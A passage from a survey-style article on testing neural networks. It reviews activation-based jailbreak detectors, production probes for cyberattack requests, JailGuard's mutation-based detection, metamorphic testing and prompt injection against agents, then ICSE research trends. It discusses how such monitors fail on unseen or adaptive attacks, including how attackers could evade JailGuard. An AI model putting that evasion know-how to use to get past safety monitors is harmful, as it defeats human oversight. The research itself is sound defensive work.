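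1. It runs the model on 100 harmful prompts and records the activations in the middle layers.
2. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data varies most, to reduce these activations to 64 directions.
3. It scores each test prompt along every direction. The simplest of its six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one prompt exceeds a threshold.

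Working with 64 directions instead of every neuron also makes the calculation practical. On the first collection, harmless prompts raised the average RACC score by only 0.8%, while jailbreaks raised it by 7.7%. However, the 100 starting prompts determine which harms the method measures. Wei and colleagues drew them from the same collections as the test prompts, so the method may miss kinds of harm that those collections lack.

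### Detectors on unfamiliar prompts

Many recent detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on seven open models. The probes were always more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. But they recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection they had not seen.

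To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful requests so that only the subject changed, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in the training data were worded, and a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on familiar data. Zhou's detector differs from these probes in that it uses counts of active neurons and was trained on several kinds of jailbreak, but high accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that either method works.

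A stricter test is to train on all the datasets but one and test on that one, repeating this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with 17 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. ROC-AUC there was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary tests, according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026).

David and Fomin used the same kind of test on 13 datasets and found an improvement that takes little extra compute. Their system adds an instruction after the user's message to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, which the system then removes so that it does not affect the reply. Average ROC-AUC on unseen datasets rose by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well, so the benefit seems to come from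 asking for a classification at all.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses in its commercial model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging over a long prompt dilutes a few high scores. If ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. One of the new designs therefore uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

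The probes also work well as a first filter. When a probe was uncertain, the system passed the prompt to a language model to classify. This happened for fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. This is the most direct evidence available on whether activation-based detectors withstand an attacker who knows about them.

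### Testing without access to activations

Google DeepMind could build these probes because it owns the model. Outsiders can't measure activations in a closed model, so most of the research uses small open ones. The largest model Zhou tested has 27 billion weights, and the largest Ren tested has seven billion. Ren and colleagues found similar results for BERT, T5 and LLaMA, which suggests that size matters little between 110 million and seven billion weights, but the largest commercial models are outside that range.

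Outsiders can still change a prompt and compare the answers. In *JailGuard*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used this idea to detect jailbreaks. Their method derives from mutation testing and is most similar to nMutant, which changes the input rather than the network. They assume that jailbreaks depend on precise wording, so small changes often make them fail, while an ordinary question still works with a typo.

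JailGuard makes up to eight variants of a prompt, for example by deleting characters, substituting synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It sends them all to the model and compares the meanings of the answers. Suppose there are three answers, and their similarities (1 means identical) are:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
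| Answer 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Answer 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

JailGuard divides each row by its sum, which gives (0.45, 0.41, 0.14) for answer 1 and (0.19, 0.19, 0.63) for answer 3. It then measures how much the rows differ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For rows P and Q,

divergence = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃).

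Here the divergence is 0.51, far above the threshold of 0.02 that the paper uses for GPT-3.5, so JailGuard flags the prompt. If every pair of answers had a similarity of 0.95, the divergence would be 0.0009. JailGuard also flags the prompt if the model refuses every variant, since the answers then agree only because the attack failed each time.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 15 types of attack against GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, a model that accepts images. It was 86.1% accurate on text and 82.9% on images. They report its accuracy on harmless inputs only as "over 80%", so it may wrongly flag almost a fifth of them. It also has to run the model on several variants of each input, although four variants worked nearly as well as eight. They warn that it may fail on unseen attacks. An attacker who knows how JailGuard works could look for prompts that still work after small changes, much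 as attackers defeated image-classifier detectors that relied on random noise.

### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is easier to apply to language models than coverage testing because it needs neither activations nor labels. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the sentiment a model assigns to a text.

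Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. Some require the answer to change in a particular way. For example, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment of a review seem stronger. If a text says that Ann is Ben's mother, swapping the names should reverse the relationship in the model's answer.

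They ran 36 of the relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and an average of 18% failed. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

Not all of these failures are real errors, because a synonym or a paraphrase can change the meaning. Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but it most likely means that about 60% were genuine. If that share holds for all the failures, the real failure rate is closer to 11% than 18%. Tests with labels found more errors overall, but metamorphic tests caught some that the labelled tests missed.

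Metamorphic testing is still least developed for long, open-ended answers. A tester can directly check whether two sentiment labels match, but needs another way to decide whether two essays say the same thing. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool behind these experiments, calls metamorphic testing of language models "still unexpectedly underexplored". *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) addresses the false alarms by investigating whether explanations of a model's answers can help a tester choose what to change, and whether an automatic check of the meaning makes the tests more valid.

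### From prompts to agents

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. The web pages and documents an agent reads may contain hidden instructions, which can make it fail in a way that a simple chatbot cannot. David and Fomin present their probe as a monitor that flags such input before the agent acts on it.

But their 13 datasets consist of prompts, and no agent carries out a task in the experiment. The results show how well a probe recognises a suspicious input, not whether the agent would have done harm. They also can't reveal an agent that does damage while following a harmless request. As with driving models, only a test of the whole task can show whether a small mistake corrects itself or grows in later steps.

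## How has the research agenda changed at software engineering conferences?

The field's first coverage tool, DeepXplore, came from outside software engineering. Pei and colleagues presented it in 2017 at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles, a computer systems conference. Pei also worked on DeepTest, a tool for testing driving models that brought neuron coverage to ICSE in 2018.

A year later, the topics at ICSE had already spread. Researchers there presented surprise adequacy, the mutation-based detector of adversarial samples and CRADLE, which tests deep learning libraries. Two short papers questioned coverage itself, so public doubts about the idea reached ICSE only one conference after the idea did. The table gives examples of how the questions developed:

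| ICSE | Work presented | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DeepTest | Do driving models cope with changed images? |
| 2019 | surprise adequacy, mutation-based detector, CRADLE | How unusual is an input, is it adversarial, and are the libraries correct? |
| 2020 | fault taxonomy, DISSECTOR, SelfOracle | What goes wrong in practice, and can a monitor notice it? |
| 2021 | RobOT, SelfChecker | Which tests improve robustness, and can a network check its own answers? |
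| 2022 | FreeFuzz | How can a fuzzer reach more library functions? |
| 2023 | NLC, study of invalid test inputs | Is there a better coverage score, and are the reported failures real? |
| 2024 | FuzzGPT | Can a language model write unusual test programs? |
| 2025 | coverage criteria for language models | Do the old criteria still work? |
| 2026 | critique of NLC | What must a coverage score guarantee? |

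Published surveys give a rough idea of the volume of research. Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, and Hu and colleagues found 90 on choosing test inputs. Each survey covers one family of methods, so both leave out most work on detectors, library bugs and faults. The counts may also overlap, since a paper that ranks inputs by coverage could appear in both.

ICSE also has a workshop on the subject, called DeepTest like the tool. It began in 2020, and the 2026 edition was the seventh. From early on it has covered both testing deep learning systems and using deep learning to test other software. The 2021 edition listed testing deep learning systems first, while the 2025 and 2026 editions listed deep learning for testing first.

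### What researchers asked for in 2019

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation sponsored a workshop in San Diego, alongside the Automated Software Engineering conference, to set research priorities. Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*. They divided the area, as the DeepTest workshop did, into software engineering for deep learning and deep learning for software engineering.

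For testing, they posed four questions: what to test, how to generate inputs, how to measure progress and how to debug a model once a test fails. Later research answered these unevenly:

| Priority in 2019 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Understand the faults that occur | a taxonomy of 92 fault types, and mutation operators based on real faults |
| Adapt fuzzing and mutation testing | many tools, with continuing disputes about whether failures are valid and mutants realistic |
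| Find coverage criteria that fit neural networks | more than forty criteria for feedforward networks, with no agreement on which to use |
| Measure the effectiveness of testing | mutation scores and groups of similar failures, but no accepted rule for when to stop |
| Find the cause of a failure | some tools for diagnosis and repair, but often still trial and error |

The third and fourth rows depend on each other. Devanbu and colleagues considered neuron coverage a plausible measure of progress, but wrote that researchers still had to establish how it related to a model's quality. Researchers produced new criteria faster than they established that relationship, and several studies that examined it found weak or inconsistent correlations.

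Debugging also remains difficult. The workshop participants warned that changing individual weights has consequences nobody can interpret, though some researchers have nonetheless edited weights, as in Arachne. The participants preferred differential analysis, in which a developer removes a feature or part of a model and observes what changes. CRADLE takes a related approach, comparing library results layer by layer.

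### Specifications and proofs

Eleven of the workshop's priorities concerned verification and validation, which includes proving that a network has some property for every input in a given range. Such a proof needs a precise statement of the property. Some properties apply to every ordinary program, such as never following a null pointer (a reference to nothing). Devanbu and colleagues wanted an equally general property for trained models.

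They explained why robustness cannot simply fill this role. Suppose a network had to satisfy

f(x) = f(x + r)

for every possible input x and every change r of at most 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester could then turn any picture of a 3 into any picture of an 8 in ten steps or fewer, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 per step. If no step may change the label, the 3 and the 8 must have the same label. The argument works for any two pictures, so the only networks that satisfy the rule give the same answer to everything.

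Researchers therefore require robustness only around selected inputs, such as the images in a test set. This restriction makes the property possible to satisfy but leaves out inputs far from the selected ones. The workshop asked for research that went beyond such samples. Tramèr's 2022 theorem on detectors still defines robustness for each normal image separately, and metamorphic relations still have to suit the task.

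Another proposal was to infer properties from a trained model instead of writing them in advance. This work continued at ICSE 2026 with a demonstration of *Prophecy*, a tool from researchers at NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Texas that infers formal properties from neuron activations. Because an inferred property describes the network's actual behavior, a person still has to decide whether that behavior is correct.

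Proofs were also hard to scale. By 2019 researchers had published more than 20 techniques for verifying networks, but Devanbu and colleagues judged that none could handle realistic models. The techniques took too long or gave inconclusive answers, so researchers tested them on small networks and small regions of the input space. One popular benchmark, a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, had orders of magnitude fewer neurons than realistic models. Workshop participants recommended shared benchmarks and regular competitions, and VNN-COMP, an annual verification competition, began in 2020.

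The other half of the agenda, deep learning for software engineering, started from the huge amounts of code, bug reports and tests already available to learn from in public repositories. Devanbu and colleagues named four promising tasks: software testing, troubleshooting, sorting bug reports and code review. They advised researchers to compare any deep learning method with a simpler one, and to design tools that work with developers instead of replacing their judgment. Their list did not include writing whole programs, which has since become a major research topic because of language models.

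### The two AI areas at ICSE 2026

ICSE 2026 accepted 321 of 1,469 research submissions, or 21.9%. The acceptance rate fell from 24.4% in the first round of submissions (161 of 660) to 19.8% in the second (160 of 809). More than half of the accepted papers, 189, first needed a major revision.

Authors had to choose one of nine research areas for each paper. ICSE's *Call for Papers* gives the two halves of the 2019 agenda separate areas:

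- "AI for Software Engineering" covers the use of AI to do software work, such as generating code, repairing programs and diagnosing failures in online services.
- "Software Engineering for AI" covers the engineering of AI systems themselves, including testing, verifying and repairing models.

A paper on using a language model to write tests for a banking program belongs in the first area, and a paper on testing the model itself belongs in the second. The boundaries are not strict. A paper on testing models could also go under "Testing and Analysis", and the program chairs could move papers between areas.

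In the conference programme, 20 sessions from Wednesday to early Friday afternoon had the heading "AI for Software Engineering" and only two had the heading "Software Engineering for AI". The first group had 87 Research Track papers and the second had ten, leaving out one that the programme lists twice. These are minimum figures, since the session numbers go up to 23 for the first area and 3 for the second, which suggests a ratio of almost eight to one.

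That ratio is rough, because papers on both subjects also appeared in other sessions. For example, *TestifAI*, which presents "tomography-based testing" for deep learning systems, shared a session with industry talks on generating tests for ordinary software. Two papers on testing deep learning compilers and frameworks shared another session with work on mobile apps.

The papers on models also show which systems now interest researchers:

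- *Why Attention Fails* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues) presents a taxonomy of faults in attention-based networks, the family that includes large language models. The 2020 taxonomy covered deep learning in general.
- *AtPatch* (Weng, Feng and colleagues) is about debugging transformers, which are built from attention layers, by correcting "over-attention".
- *MazeBreaker* (Lin, Ma and colleagues) uses several learning agents to find jailbreaks, so it tests a model's refusals instead of its accuracy on labelled inputs.
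- *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun) enforces rules on language model agents while they run, which makes it a successor to runtime monitors for classifiers.

Work on driving also continues. Stocco, who helped develop SelfOracle, wrote *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* with three other researchers. Its title suggests that it uses forecasts to direct testing, whereas SelfOracle used them to warn of trouble on the road.

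### Comparing 2025 with 2026

Session headings cannot show a change over time, because DBLP's *47th ICSE 2025* (2025), a list of that year's papers, does not sort them by area. Titles allow a fairer comparison. The table counts a title in the first row if it contains "LLM", "language model" or "GPT", and in the second if it contains "deep learning", "neural network" or "DNN". For 2026, it covers Research Track talks from Wednesday to early Friday afternoon. The totals are approximate:

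| Title mentions | ICSE 2025 (245 papers) | ICSE 2026 (274 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 61 (25%) | 78 (28%) |
| Deep learning or neural networks | 9 (4%) | 8 (3%) |

In both years, far more titles mention language models than deep learning or neural networks. Most of the language model papers are about programming tasks, such as generating code, writing unit tests or repairing bugs. The shares changed little between the two years, so most of the shift towards language models must have happened before 2025. Counts from two conferences cannot show when the shift began or how fast it happened.

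The topics in the smaller group did change. In 2025, six of the nine papers were about testing, verifying, diagnosing or repairing networks. In 2026, only two of the eight clearly were, *TestifAI* and *Why Attention Fails*. Of the other six, four dealt with deep learning libraries, frameworks or compilers, and two with dividing networks into reusable modules. The count leaves out the critique of NLC, which was also an ICSE 2026 paper, so the real number of testing and repair papers that year is at least three. A drop from six to three or so could easily be due to chance.

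Searching titles for a few words also misses relevant papers. The 2025 list includes *μPRL*, a mutation testing method for deep reinforcement learning (in which a network learns by trial and error), and several papers on fairness testing whose titles mention neither neural networks nor deep learning. The study of coverage criteria for large language models counts as a language model paper, although it continues the work that began with DeepXplore. Some of the apparent move away from testing networks is therefore a shift to testing different networks.

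The counts show that ICSE now has far more papers on using language models for software work than on testing neural networks. They do not show that researchers publish fewer papers on testing networks than in 2019, because a small share of a large conference can still be a substantial number of papers.

### Has practice followed?

Guidance for professional testers soon included neuron coverage. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, describes it along with related criteria such as sign-sign coverage. So does the 2021 syllabus for AI testers from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which runs certification schemes. This is evidence that testers are aware of the criteria, but it doesn't show that they use them. Both documents also appeared before much of the research that questioned the criteria.

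Coverage scores are hard to fit into the descriptions of everyday practice in 2019. Devanbu and colleagues wrote that teams often had no formal requirements for a model. Teams chose a measure such as accuracy, set a threshold and rarely looked for further improvement once the model passed. When something went wrong, engineers relied on experience to change the data, the network's structure or the training settings. They did rigorous testing and retraining after release only when a failure was serious. A low coverage score would not have helped much in this process, because it does not tell engineers what to change.

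Data took up most of the effort. This agrees with the survey behind the fault taxonomy, in which almost all developers had run into problems with training data. For such teams, a tool that finds wrong labels may be more useful than one that finds inactive neurons. Researchers still ask practitioners about their work. ICSE 2025, for example, included *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues), an interview study on testing models that change over time.

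ICSE's Software Engineering in Practice track gives a more recent, though indirect, view of industry. In 2026, none of the roughly 70 talks scheduled between Wednesday and early Friday afternoon had a title that mentioned neuron coverage or any other coverage criterion for networks. Many described how companies use language models. Google engineers presented a system that diagnoses failed integration tests, Uber described automated test generation and Atlassian evaluated automated code review. Testing, troubleshooting and code review were three of the four tasks that participants in the 2019 workshop had considered promising.

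This is weak evidence about what companies do internally. Firms choose which work to present, and a team that routinely uses a coverage tool may see no reason to give a talk about it. Still, if companies normally required neuron coverage testing before releasing models, it would probably have come up in at least one of so many industrial talks.

Other methods have clearer links to practice. Library testing gives developers specific bugs to fix, and maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow confirmed dozens of previously unknown bugs that FreeFuzz, TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT found. Established debugging methods also work on systems built around language models. *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, which researchers from the University of California, Davis and Amazon Web Services presented at ICSE 2026, uses an older technique that repeatedly removes parts of a failing input until only the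 parts needed to cause the failure remain.

Activations also have a commercial use in monitoring, as in Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests. These probes learn from labelled examples of the behaviour the company wants to catch, whereas neuron coverage counts every neuron equally.
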